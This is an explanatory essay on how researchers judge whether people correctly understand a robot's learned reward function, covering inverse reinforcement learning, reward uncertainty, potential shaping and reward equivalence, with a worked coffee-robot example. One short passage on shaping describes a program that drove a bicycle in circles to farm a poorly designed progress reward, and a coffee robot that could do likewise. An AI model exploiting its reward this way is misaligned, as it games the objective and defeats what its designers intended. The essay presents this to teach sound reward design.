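# What Counts as a Correct Belief About a Robot's Learned Reward Function

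## A person's belief about a robot's learned reward

A reward function is a rule that scores a robot's behaviour, with higher scores for better behaviour. Many robots choose what to do by searching for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule as an equation. This works well enough when the task is to arrive quickly, but badly when the task is to drive safely, because nobody has a ready equation for safety, and cautious and aggressive drivers would want different equations anyway. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) surveys the alternative, in which the robot infers the function from people who show it the task, correct it, or tell it which of two attempts they prefer. The inferred function is the robot's learned reward.

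People who teach a robot form a belief about what it learned, and that belief guides what they teach next and how far they trust the robot. Researchers in human-robot interaction therefore test it by asking teachers or onlookers about the robot and scoring their answers. The hard part of scoring is deciding which answers are correct, because several facts about the robot could serve as the standard, and a person can be right about one and wrong about another.

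### Rewards, returns and policies

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states a robot can be in, the actions it can take, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward function. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in every state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one trip across a room, and its return is the total reward collected along it. Solving the process means finding a policy with the highest possible return. Some authors multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that early reward counts for more. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum.

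Much of the work on people's beliefs assumes a linear reward. The designer picks some features, which are measured properties of behaviour, and the reward is their weighted sum. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is the list of weights, then R(s) = w·φ(s). The return of a trajectory ξ is then w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists the total of each feature over the trajectory. The return therefore depends only on these totals, not on the order of events. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use four features for an arm that carries a coffee cup over a cluttered table: the hand's distance from a laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table, and how upright the cup stays.

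Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* that a reward function that is linear in its features is not restrictive in principle, because the features can be as complicated as one likes. But complicated features can make it harder to test people's beliefs about the reward, since nobody can report the weight of a feature they cannot recognise.

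A simpler coffee robot carries a cup across a living room to a table 6 metres away, measured in a straight line. Its learned reward has three features (metres travelled, metres near a person, metres on a rug) with weights (−1, −3, −0.5). Each metre of travel lowers the reward by 1 point, plus 3 more if it is near a person and another half point if it is on the rug. The robot can take four routes.

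| Route | Metres travelled | Metres near a person | Metres on the rug | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 | −12 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 0 | −13 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 0 | −18 |
| D | 20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

Route A loses 10 points for distance and 2 for the rug. Route C is the straight line, and most of it runs close to a person. Route D avoids both the person and the rug but is very long. The robot takes A, which scores one point higher than B. Its policy also gives an action for every other spot in the room where the robot might be.

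### Where the weights come from

Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. The robot looks for weights w under which the demonstrated trajectories would have been good choices. The teacher may be imperfect, so a common model makes the probability of showing a trajectory ξ proportional to exp(β w·φ(ξ)), where β measures how reliably the teacher acts on the weights. At β = 0 the demonstrations are random, and as β grows the teacher shows the best trajectory more often.

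Comparisons work on the same principle. The robot presents two trajectories, the person picks one, and the model gives the probability of the pick:

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

A person who shared the coffee robot's weights would choose route A over route B about 73% of the time, because A's return is one point higher. They would choose A over D more than 99.9% of the time. The robot uses the same formula in reverse to infer weights from choices, so if someone keeps picking B, weights that favour B become more probable.

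People can also teach a robot by scoring single attempts, say 0 for a collision and 1 for success, though Habibian and colleagues note that people find it hard to score consistently on an absolute scale. Another way to teach is to push the robot. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats a push on a robot arm carrying a mug as evidence about the weights the person has in mind, where older controllers would have treated it as a disturbance and returned to the planned path. Imitation learning, a popular family of methods, copies the mapping from states to actions without learning a reward, so people have no learned reward to hold beliefs about.

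In the work of Losey and colleagues, the robot does not know the person's true weights. A test of the teacher's understanding reverses the roles, since the person does not know the robot's weights. The teacher's belief is correct if it matches the reward the robot has, even if the teacher wants a different one. If the robot loses only half a point per metre on the rug, a teacher who wants it to stay off the rug entirely is still correct to report that penalty.

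The two can easily differ. Merker and colleagues describe a teacher who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and avoiding collisions, and whose hand passes a nearby laptop at widely varying distances. The teacher cares about the laptop but has too many things to control at once. From the demonstrations alone, the robot cannot tell whether the laptop doesn't matter or the teacher was busy. In the model above, if each feature has its own β and the laptop's is zero, the demonstrations are equally likely under every possible laptop weight. The teacher knows that laptops matter and has no particular reason to suspect that the robot hasn't learned this.

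The robot's own state may also be less definite than three numbers. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot keeps a probability distribution over weights and asks comparison questions where that distribution is widest. The coffee robot's (−1, −3, −0.5) is best read as a single settled estimate.

### Why test the teacher

The practical argument is that people teach better when they know what the robot hasn't learned. Habibian and colleagues describe someone teaching a car to drive on highways. Without feedback, the teacher demonstrates a bit of everything. If the teacher finds out that the car is uncertain about merging, they can demonstrate that.

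In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues tested whether people give a robot better demonstrations after watching what it has learned or being told what it is uncertain about. Twelve people gave a real robot arm extra demonstrations under three conditions. The robot either simply requested them, first carried out the task as it had currently learned it so that the person could spot the fault, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers then retrained the reward and measured how well the trajectories it selected scored on the true objective. Naming the feature raised the normalised score by 0.021 on average. Unguided demonstrations lowered it by 0.018 and demonstrations given after watching the robot lowered it by 0.016, with no statistically significant difference between the two. These are small effects in a small sample, the robot's explanation was always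 correct by design, and the gain depends on a learning rule that treated the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the named feature. Still, watching the robot act did not help, even though most teachers would expect to find out what it had learned that way.

A teacher who sees a robot fail repeatedly may conclude that it is learning nothing and tell it to try something else, a mistake *Grounding Insight* (2026) describes when discussing why teachers need better signals. Observers also attribute goals to robots that are not in their reward. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed nine people videos of a program learning to cross a frozen lake full of holes, and found the belief that it was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible". Its reward had no term for safety. In a follow-up with 34 people, the researchers explained the reward structure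 beforehand. One robot earned reward for reducing distance and a bonus of 1,000 for delivering a box of medication across a table, and observers still thought it was trying to place the box safely.

The robot's reward has no term for care, but it does favour careful pushing, because a robot that knocks the box off the table loses the bonus. A grader who compares these people's answer with the list of reward terms would mark it wrong, but one who checks whether they can predict what the robot will do might well mark it right.

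### Several possible keys

Researchers can avoid the problem by asking people to rate their own understanding. Habibian and colleagues cite questionnaires that ask users how far they agree with statements such as "I could tell what the robot had learned". This method doesn't require a correct answer to compare against, but it only measures how well informed people feel. The onlookers who mistakenly saw a safety goal might have sincerely agreed with that statement.

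In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson and colleagues directly scored people's beliefs about a program that played a simple strategy game. Participants watched it play, predicted its next moves, and described in their own words how it made decisions. The researchers combined the predictions and descriptions into one score. People who saw bars that broke the program's expected reward into components scored significantly higher than people who did not. However, the score doesn't separate the ability to describe how the program decides from the ability to predict what it will do.

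Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, found no comprehensive method for assessing whether people understand a reward, and proposed four tests. A person can describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several trajectories, or demonstrate the trajectory they think is best for the robot. The first two tests are scored against the robot's features and weights, and the other two against which trajectories earn a high return. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, ran four such measures on human subjects and found that the scores varied together in two separate groups, one for agreement on features and weights and one for agreement on policies. The choice of what to score against therefore seems to matter, since the tests measure at least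 two things a person can be right about.

A person's belief could be checked against the reward's weights or against the robot's behaviour, and there are reasons to favour each. The robot computes with the weights, and someone who knows them can in principle work out its behaviour in situations they have never seen. But Sanneman and Shah warn that people who know every feature and weight may still fail to turn them into a good plan. Huang and colleagues go further and argue that people can understand a robot without being able to write down its objective, as long as they have a qualitative grasp of its trade-offs. Their simulated car had the weights (−64, −0.1, −1, −0.1, −0.5) on closeness to another car, acceleration, change from the initial speed, turning and distance from the goal, and no passenger could be expected to state such numbers. The researchers also ruled out asking people to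 drive as the car would, because people drive in their own style, and instead had them pick the car's trajectory out of four.

Behaviour has the opposite weakness of revealing too little about the reward. On an empty highway, Huang and colleagues' car keeps its lane at the speed limit whether it values safety or speed more, so a passenger could predict that trip perfectly without knowing the trade-off. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) gives the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything, under which every policy is optimal. No route would contradict a report that the coffee robot's weights are (0, 0, 0), but nobody could predict a route from that report.

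A person whose estimate of the reward weights is nearly right may still be far off about the robot's behaviour. Habibian and colleagues make this point about robots that learn from people, where researchers often prefer to measure regret, the return lost by acting on the wrong weights. The same point applies when a person is learning about a robot.

### Four people and one robot

Suppose four people spend an afternoon with the coffee robot and then report what they think its reward is. Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dee each give three weights, and Dee adds a term of her own.

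| Respondent | Metres travelled | Metres near a person | Metres on the rug | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | −1 | −3 | −0.5 | none |
| Ana | −2 | −6 | −1 | none |
| Ben | −1 | −2.4 | −0.5 | none |
| Cleo | −1 | −6 | −2 | none |
| Dee | −1 | −3 | −0.5 | +1 per metre of progress towards the goal |

Each of Ana's weights is exactly double the robot's. Ben has two of the three weights right but sets the penalty for walking near a person slightly too low. Cleo has the penalty for distance right but thinks the penalties for people and rugs are much larger than they are. Dee has all three weights exactly right but also believes in a bonus that the robot's reward does not include. She thinks the robot gains a point for each metre closer it gets to the goal, measured in a straight line, and loses a point for each metre it moves away. Theorists call this kind of addition potential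 shaping, and it does not change which policies are best.

Which of the four understands the robot?

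## Which object the belief is checked against

To mark the four answers, a researcher must first decide what "the robot's reward" refers to. It could mean the reward the teacher wants the robot to have, the reward the robot has learned, the probability distribution over rewards that the robot keeps while it learns, or the behaviour that its planner (the program that searches for a good route) produces. The choice would hardly matter if the robot had learned perfectly, had no remaining uncertainty and planned without error.

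### The reward wanted, the reward learned and the route taken

Suppose the coffee robot's teacher wants a penalty of 4 points for every metre on the rug, but the robot has learned a penalty of half a point. If she reports −4, she describes her own wishes correctly but the robot's reward incorrectly. Under her weights, route B is best, with −13, while route A scores −26. If a researcher asks her to draw the route the robot will take, she may well draw B, the route she wants, although the robot takes A.

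Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, measure these two gaps separately for a robot that learns from people's choices between trajectories. "Human error" is the difference between what the robot has learned and what the person thinks it has learned. "Robot regret" is how far the learned behaviour falls short of what the person wants. When the robot chose its questions only to learn as much as possible, people found out no more about its learning than they did from random questions. When it chose them only to reveal what it had learned, it learned no more from people's answers than it did with random questions. So either gap can shrink while the other remains.

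A robot with a weak planner can fail to choose the route that its learned reward ranks highest. Suppose the coffee robot's planner starts from the straight line, tries small sideways shifts and stops when no small shift raises the return. It moves from route C to route B and stops there, because a sofa stands between B and A. The robot takes B, which has a return of −13, although its own reward gives A −12. Someone who knows the weights exactly and works out the best route wrongly predicts A. Someone who mistakenly thinks each metre of rug lowers the return by a full point gives A −14 and correctly predicts B. A researcher who works out the "correct" route with a better planner than the robot's would score both people against a route the robot never takes.

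A robot can also behave well despite a gap in its learned reward. In simulations, Merker and colleagues trained an arm on demonstrations that neglected one of four features at a time. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the trajectories chosen using the learned reward were good from the start. The researchers' explanation is that trajectories that do well on the other three features can also do well on the fourth. An onlooker who sees such an arm stay low and says it has learned to do so is right about its behaviour, but the arm did not learn this from the demonstrations.

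A robot usually infers a reward function from people and then optimises that same function. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a recommender that can infer one function and optimise another. Twelve engineering students searched a simulated town for threats, and at each site the recommender advised them whether to use an armoured robot, which protects health but takes time. One version inferred how much the student valued health against time and used this to predict the student's choices, but it optimised its own fixed weights. Another version optimised the weights it had inferred, and the students gave it higher trust ratings after the mission (p = 0.014). A student who believed that the first version had inferred her priorities would be right, but she would mispredict its advice if she assumed it acted on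 them. Bhat and colleagues did not test beliefs, but a study that did would have to specify which of the first version's two reward functions a correct belief should match.

### When the robot is unsure

So far the coffee robot has had one settled list of weights. Suppose instead that its teacher has told it to "mind the rug", which could mean keeping off the rug or staying on it to protect the floorboards. The robot is sure of its other two weights, but gives half its probability to +1 per metre on the rug and half to −1, so its mean rug weight is 0.

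A route E, slightly shorter than A, makes the consequences clearer.

| Route | Metres travelled | Metres near a person | Metres on the rug | Return if rug is +1 | Return if rug is −1 | Return at the mean, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 | −6 | −14 | −10 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 0 | −13 | −13 | −13 |
| E | 9.8 | 0 | 3.5 | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.8 |

The mean reward gives the rug a weight of 0, and the robot assigns that reward no probability. The mean still has a strong claim to be the answer key, because with a linear reward, a route's expected return over the whole distribution equals its return under the mean weights. A robot that maximises expected return therefore behaves as if the rug weight were 0, and it takes E. E isn't the best route under a rug weight of either +1 or −1, but it is a sensible hedge. It falls 0.3 points short of the best route in both cases, while A could fall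 short by 1 and B by 7. An onlooker who reports a rug weight of 0 will predict every route correctly, even though that weight matches none of the rewards the robot considers possible.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) covers a 2011 proof by Choi and Kim that the mean of a belief over reward functions can be a reward whose best policy is inconsistent with the expert's demonstrations. This can happen because the average includes possibly infinitely many rewards that conflict with the demonstrations. Choi and Kim recommended using the most probable reward instead. Both choices are in use, according to *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), so two robots with identical evidence can learn different rewards.

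The most probable value has faults of its own. If the robot gives 51% to −1 and 49% to +1, the most probable weight is −1, and a robot that acts on it takes B. If the percentages swap, it takes A, although the mean has moved only from −0.02 to 0.02. The most probable value can also misrepresent the rest of the distribution. If the robot gives 30% to +1 and 10% to each of seven values between −0.5 and −2, its most probable weight implies that it favours rugs, although it gives 70% to the possibility that it should avoid them.

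Back in the even split, three more reports are half right:

- The teacher meant that the robot should keep off the rug. If she says it has learned to keep off, she is right about what she wants and wrong about the distribution, which gives that reading only half.
- An onlooker who says the robot is indifferent to the rug is right about the mean, but the distribution rules indifference out.
- Someone who has watched the robot take E ten times may correctly predict an eleventh and wrongly conclude that the robot has settled the matter.

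What to check the belief against depends on what the answer is for. To predict behaviour, the researcher should use whichever summary the planner acts on, and has to look up which one that is. For deciding what to teach next, the spread of the robot's distribution over reward functions matters more than its centre. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues for keeping the uncertainty because it shows where the robot has seen no demonstrations, and so where new ones would help. A teacher who confidently reports 0 for the rug will not think to explain what she meant by "mind".

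Scoring a report against the robot's whole distribution can give a different result from scoring it against the mean. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) scale each list of weights to length one, which sets aside whether rewards that differ only in scale are the same. They then compare two lists by their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their measure of alignment averages this dot product over the robot's distribution instead of applying it to the mean, because the mean can score a perfect 1 while the robot is still very unsure. This happens after a single lesson that rules out exactly the half of all directions that point away from the correct one. The average over the distribution is then about 0.64 with two weights and 0.27 with nine.

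Mirenzi and Admoni compare the robot with the intended reward, but the same arithmetic applies to a person who reports weights. The best possible single answer would score 0.27 against that nine-weight distribution, so a low score might reflect the robot's uncertainty rather than the person's misunderstanding of the robot. A researcher would have to compare each person's score with the best possible score.

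People can't state a distribution over nine weights, so studies summarize it. Habibian and colleagues (2021) work out the best trajectory for each reward the robot considers possible, then record the mean and standard deviation of each feature over those trajectories. For the coffee robot, half the probability leads to route A and half to B (leaving E out), so the summary for the rug is a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres. Someone who says "I can't tell whether it will cross the rug" is right. This summary leaves out any uncertainty that doesn't affect the route. If the robot were uncertain between rug weights of −2 and −4, it would take B either way and the standard deviation would be zero.

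They then tested whether onlookers can pick up a robot's uncertainty. Fifty people recruited online watched an arm ask questions and rated from 1 to 5 how well it understood each of three preferences: its height, its distance from a ball, and whether it should end above a bowl. The experimenters had made the robot unsure about height alone in one scenario, and about both height and distance from the ball in the other. In both, people rated the uncertain preferences lower than the others (p < .001). The robot had picked its questions to be as revealing as possible, so this is close to a best case. The answer key was also coarse, so the study could show that people told "sure" from "unsure", but not whether they knew how unsure the robot was.

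Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025) proposed in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* that a robot learner should start each statement with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on how its probability is spread across the possible rules. Otherwise a learner that says "Reds belong in Pile 1" may sound certain when it is still choosing between red cards and diamonds.

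### The key changes during teaching

The robot's distribution changes with every lesson. Suppose the coffee robot asks its teacher to choose between routes A and B, and she picks B. Under the choice formula, that answer has a probability of 73% if the rug weight is −1 and less than 0.1% if it is +1. The robot's probability for −1 rises from 50% to 99.9%. A visitor who said just before the question that the robot hadn't worked out what to do about the rug would have been right, but would be wrong to say it a minute later. Each statement about the robot therefore needs a time stamp, and so does the robot state used to score it.

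*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) checks a teacher's belief against what the learner knows at that moment. Participants taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins by colour, fill, number or shape, and had to end the session when they thought it knew the rule. They earned an extra dollar for stopping at the exact step when the learner learned it, and the bonus shrank with each extra step. If they tried to stop too early, the session went on. The researchers counted both kinds of error, premature attempts to stop and cards shown after the learner knew the rule.

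In the main condition, the learner also modelled what the teacher thought it knew and spoke up when that seemed mistaken. Among the 30 people analysed, teachers of this learner needed fewer cards before they successfully ended the session than teachers of a learner without such a model (p < 0.044). However, the overall test across the three conditions was only marginal, and there was no difference in surplus cards or in teachers' confidence that they understood what the learner knew. The task has an exact stopping point because the list of card rules is finite and the learner can eliminate all but one. A robot with continuous weights has no such point, so a researcher would have to choose a threshold.

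Beliefs go out of date most easily when several people teach the same robot. Mirenzi and Admoni call any difference between the learner's distribution and a teacher's belief about it "drift", and they measure it in bits. A lesson that rules out half of the remaining rewards is worth one bit, and a lesson that rules out three quarters is worth two. If one family member gives the two-bit lesson while another is out, the absent one is two bits behind. A teacher who missed the question about routes A and B is almost exactly one bit behind the coffee robot.

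This method is exact only if lessons rule rewards out completely. In the simulations, lessons only made rewards less probable, so the researchers measured drift by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Four simulated teachers took turns of two rounds each. When every teacher always knew the learner's current distribution, reaching an alignment of 0.8 took about 0.8 rounds per weight. When they knew only about their own lessons, it took about 1.1. When the robot began each turn with a statement correcting the teacher's belief about the learner, it took about 0.95. Teachers with out-of-date beliefs wasted rounds teaching what the learner already knew.

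### Fixing the key in advance

Researchers can set the correct answer before a study starts instead of having to discover it. The simplest way is to fix the reward that participants are supposed to want. *CRED* (2026), a study of robots that learn from preferences, told participants that the robot could cross grass but that such routes might use more energy. The researchers chose these instructions to define a ground-truth reward, then measured how well the rewards they inferred from people's choices correlated with it. This method relies on people adopting the preference they are given. If someone simply dislikes seeing a robot on a lawn, the ground-truth reward is wrong for that person.

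Mirenzi and Admoni also fixed the wanted reward. In their study, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. The reward had three features for each object: how far it lay to the side of the plate, how far in front or behind, and minus the square of its distance from the plate. Each feature had a weight, nine in all, and the three weights for an object are enough to encode its preferred spot. Participants saw a picture of the correct arrangement, so they knew the goal. They taught by building two arrangements and marking the better one. Every two rounds, they handed over to a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they could not see.

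In some blocks, the robot began each of the participant's rounds with an "understanding statement", a pair of arrangements with one marked as preferred, to show something it had already learned. One kind of statement summarised the mean of the robot's distribution. The other was chosen to best correct what the teacher probably believed about the robot. Participants completed the sentence "The robot believes ..." before continuing, and after each turn they rated how much the robot had learned about each object.

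With corrective statements, the robot's final alignment with the true reward was higher than without statements (p = .006) and higher than with summaries of the mean (p = .018). The effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the within-person differences. Participants' own teaching also reduced regret more with corrective statements than without statements, but not significantly more than with summaries. All these outcomes compare the robot with the true reward. The paper does not report how well people's ratings of what the robot had learned matched the robot's distribution, although the robot's state was recorded at every round. The conclusion that the statements improved people's beliefs is therefore inferred from better teaching. In the simulations, the researchers could compute a teacher's belief about the learner and its error exactly, but with real people they had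 to assume that teachers updated as the learner did and took in every statement.

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, set rules in advance for what the robot would learn from each lesson. They asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot a variant of Sudoku played with tokens of different shapes, colours and sizes. In each of up to 25 rounds, the teacher showed the robot three tokens and typed, in at most ten words, what they meant to teach. Under the rules, three tokens of different colours taught "unique colours", and three blue tokens taught "blue". A language model matched the typed intention to the list of concepts. The mismatch score is the share of the concepts learned in that round that the teacher had not intended, or 1 if the robot learned nothing.

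One group of 50 received feedback based on this score, a second heard only whether the robot had learned anything, and a third got no such feedback. Their average teaching scores were 10.52, 9.54 and 8.88, or 81%, 73% and 68% of the maximum. The difference between the first two groups was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test. The researchers conclude that the feedback improved people's understanding, but the first group agreed least that they had a correct mental model of how the robot learns (2.06 out of 5, against 2.24 and 2.28).

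The key in this study is exact, but the score built on it has problems. In one of the researchers' examples, a teacher intends to show different shapes and colours, and the robot learns only the colours. They give this a mismatch of 0.5, which requires dividing by the number of concepts she intended. Their formula actually gives 0, because the one concept the robot learned was intended. The formula therefore doesn't penalise a teacher for wrongly expecting the robot to learn something extra, as long as it learns something she intended. A teacher's intention is also not quite the same as her belief about what the robot has learned. Just after pressing the button, she may notice that she showed two circles and that the lesson on shapes must have failed.

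Merker and colleagues gave a real robot arm a fixed starting set of demonstrations that deliberately left one feature underspecified, distance from a person in the first task and distance from a laptop in the second. The twelve participants did not know which feature it was. Besides measuring the gain in reward, the researchers asked participants what they had concentrated on, which is more direct evidence of their beliefs. Participants overwhelmingly reported emphasising the underspecified feature when the robot had named it, but often picked the wrong one when they had only watched the robot act. The researchers could call those choices wrong only because they had chosen which feature to leave underspecified.

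People who knew which feature the robot was missing could still disagree about what it needed to learn. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others kept the arm as far away as they could. In the task about distance from a person, the standard deviation of that distance was 0.099 when the robot named the feature, compared with 0.022 when it gave no guidance and 0.031 when people watched it first. An answer key that lists only the feature's name would mark all of these participants correct.

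When researchers set the correct answer in advance, they can score beliefs against it exactly and change one thing at a time. But this method can't show how people fare with a robot they have taught themselves, which may have several gaps at once or gaps that are hard to name. Merker and colleagues told everyone the four goals at the outset and reminded them before each condition, so nobody had to work out what mattered. Their participants also never encountered a robot that had misjudged its own gaps. Even when researchers specify the reward they want, they still have to extract the reward the robot learned after training, which is harder when that reward is a neural network.

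## When two different rewards count as the same

Suppose a researcher uses the coffee robot's learned reward, with weights (−1, −3, −0.5), as the correct answer. Ana reports weights of (−2, −6, −1), which are all wrong, and Dee reports a reward with a bonus that the robot's reward lacks. Yet a robot with either of these rewards would take the same routes as the coffee robot. Infinitely many reward functions would produce those routes, so the researcher also has to decide which of them to accept as the same answer. An equivalence class is the set of reward functions that someone treats as the same for a stated purpose.

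### Changes that leave the best behaviour alone

The simplest change is positive scaling, which multiplies the whole reward by a constant greater than zero. Ana's reward is twice the robot's, so every return doubles and the order of the routes stays the same.

| Route | Robot | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | −24 | −12 | −18 | −6 |
| B | −13 | −26 | −11.8 | −19 | −7 |
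| C | −18 | −36 | −15.6 | −30 | −12 |
| D | −20 | −40 | −20 | −20 | −14 |

You can't multiply Ben's or Cleo's returns by a single number to get the robot's. Ben's weights rank route B above A, and Cleo's keep A first but rank D above C.

Dee's returns are the robot's plus 6. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed why additions like hers leave the best policy unchanged. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s'. This is potential shaping. Over a trip of three steps, discounting each addition for the time at which it arrives, the robot collects

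(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)).

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, write the result for a trip of T steps:

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the starting state, Φ(s₀), doesn't depend on what the robot does. If the trip never ends and γ is below 1, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero, as long as the potentials are bounded. If the trip ends, shaping requires the final state to have a potential of zero. Either way, shaping changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so comparisons between policies stay the same. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, adds that near-optimal policies therefore also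 stay near-optimal.

With γ = 1, Dee's bonus is the change in a potential equal to minus the straight-line distance to the table. The potential is −6 at the start and 0 at the table, so every route between them earns 0 − (−6) = 6 points in total. Route D takes an indirect 20-metre path and earns the same 6 points as the straight line.

This works only because Dee also takes a point away for each metre lost. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which the designers rewarded a program for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The coffee robot would do something similar if it earned 3 points per metre of progress and lost nothing for retreating. After the 1-point penalty for each metre travelled, it would earn 2 points for a metre forward and lose 1 for a metre back, so it could gain a point each time it went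 a metre forward and back. A bonus for every metre travelled in any direction isn't shaping either. An extra point per metre cancels the robot's distance penalty and makes the 20-metre route D the best, with a return of 0.

Dee is right only as long as every trip ends at the table. Suppose the robot could abandon the job at the start for a penalty of 8 points. It would, because −8 is better than route A's −12. Under Dee's reward, route A scores −6 and abandonment scores −8, so she would expect a delivery. She would be wrong because her potential is −6 where the abandoned trip ends, and shaping requires it to be 0 there.

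Discounting would also make her wrong. If γ were 0.9 for each one-metre step, a flat point per metre of progress would be worth 4.69 on a straight six-metre trip and 4.22 if the robot waited one step first, so her bonus would favour leaving early. The shaping formula would instead give 1.5 points for the first metre, 1.4 for the second and so on, which comes to 6 after discounting, with or without the wait. It would also give 0.6 for a step spent standing still at the start. Single steps of a loop can earn shaping reward, but looping can't raise the total. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that loops earn none. A robot that stood still for ever would collect 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 and so on, which also adds up to 6.

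Ng and colleagues also proved that scaling and potential shaping are the only safe changes for someone who knows nothing about the environment, because any other change can lead to a worse policy in some environment. Jenner and colleagues showed that shaping remains the only safe addition even for someone who knows that certain moves are impossible. Their result requires that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, the robot could have separate actions for reaching them.

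More changes to a reward leave it equivalent when there is a single, known environment. Suppose a fifth visitor, Eli, has noticed that the coffee spills on about one metre of rug in ten. He reports that the robot loses 5 points for each spill and nothing for the rug. The robot's reward actually has no term for spills and falls by half a point on every metre of rug. On average the two penalties are equal, since 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so every route has the same expected return under both. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this S'-redistribution, where S' stands for the next state. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. It also allows any reward for events that cannot happen, so Eli's belief would still count as correct if he thought the robot would earn a million points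 for driving through a wall.

### Four standards of sameness

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked which rewards would still fit if a learner had unlimited data of one kind. Usually more than one does, in which case they call the reward partially identifiable. They were considering a machine inferring a person's reward, but the same mathematics applies to a person inferring a robot's. Their results, together with later work by Skalse and Abate, give a graded set of standards for treating two rewards as the same.

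The loosest standard counts two rewards as the same if they have the same best policies in one environment. The changes it permits are called optimality-preserving transformations. Such a transformation gives each state any new value, then sets the rewards so that the best actions yield exactly that value and all other actions fall short by any amount. If we treat the coffee robot's room as a single choice among four routes, any rewards are allowed as long as A's is strictly the highest, such as −12 for A and −1,000 for each of the others.

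Unlimited demonstrations by a perfect demonstrator can narrow the reward down to this class but no further, and only if the demonstrator shows every best action where several tie. An onlooker who has watched the robot take A a hundred times has evidence that fits Cleo's weights and the robot's equally well. The onlooker learns even less about places the demonstrator never visits, only that going there would not have been better.

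A stricter standard requires two rewards to put all policies in the same order, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards do this exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping and redistribution. Ranking the four routes correctly is not enough, because the order also covers policies that choose among routes at random. The weights (−1, −3.4, −0.5) rank the routes A, B, C, D, just as the robot's do. But the two rewards disagree on whether route B is better than a policy that takes A four times in five and C otherwise. Under the robot's reward, B is better, with −13 against −13.2. Under the other weights, the mixture is better, with −13.52 against −13.8.

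Perfect demonstrations are almost never enough to determine a reward's full ranking of policies. In any environment with more than one state or more than two actions, some pairs of rewards have all the same best actions but rank the other policies differently. Choices between gambles over whole trips, such as trip B for certain or a four-in-five chance of trip A, do provide enough information to determine the full ranking.

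The next standard applies the model of an imperfect teacher, with its reliability β, to single actions instead of whole trajectories. Two rewards count as the same if this noisily rational agent would choose actions with the same probabilities under both. Shaping and redistribution leave these probabilities unchanged, but scaling changes them. With β = 1, the agent chooses A over B 73% of the time under the robot's weights and 88% under Ana's.

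A demonstrator who errs in this way reveals more than a perfect one, because how often it errs depends on the size of the gap. But the learner has to know β. If Ana saw a robot choose A over B 73% of the time and assumed its β was 0.5 when it was 1, she would infer a gap of two points instead of one, and weights twice as large as they should be. Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of learner can still recover the right order of policies if it is wrong about β, but not if it is wrong about anything else in the choice rule. Ana's report could therefore come from misjudging how consistently the robot follows its reward, even if she understood its priorities perfectly.

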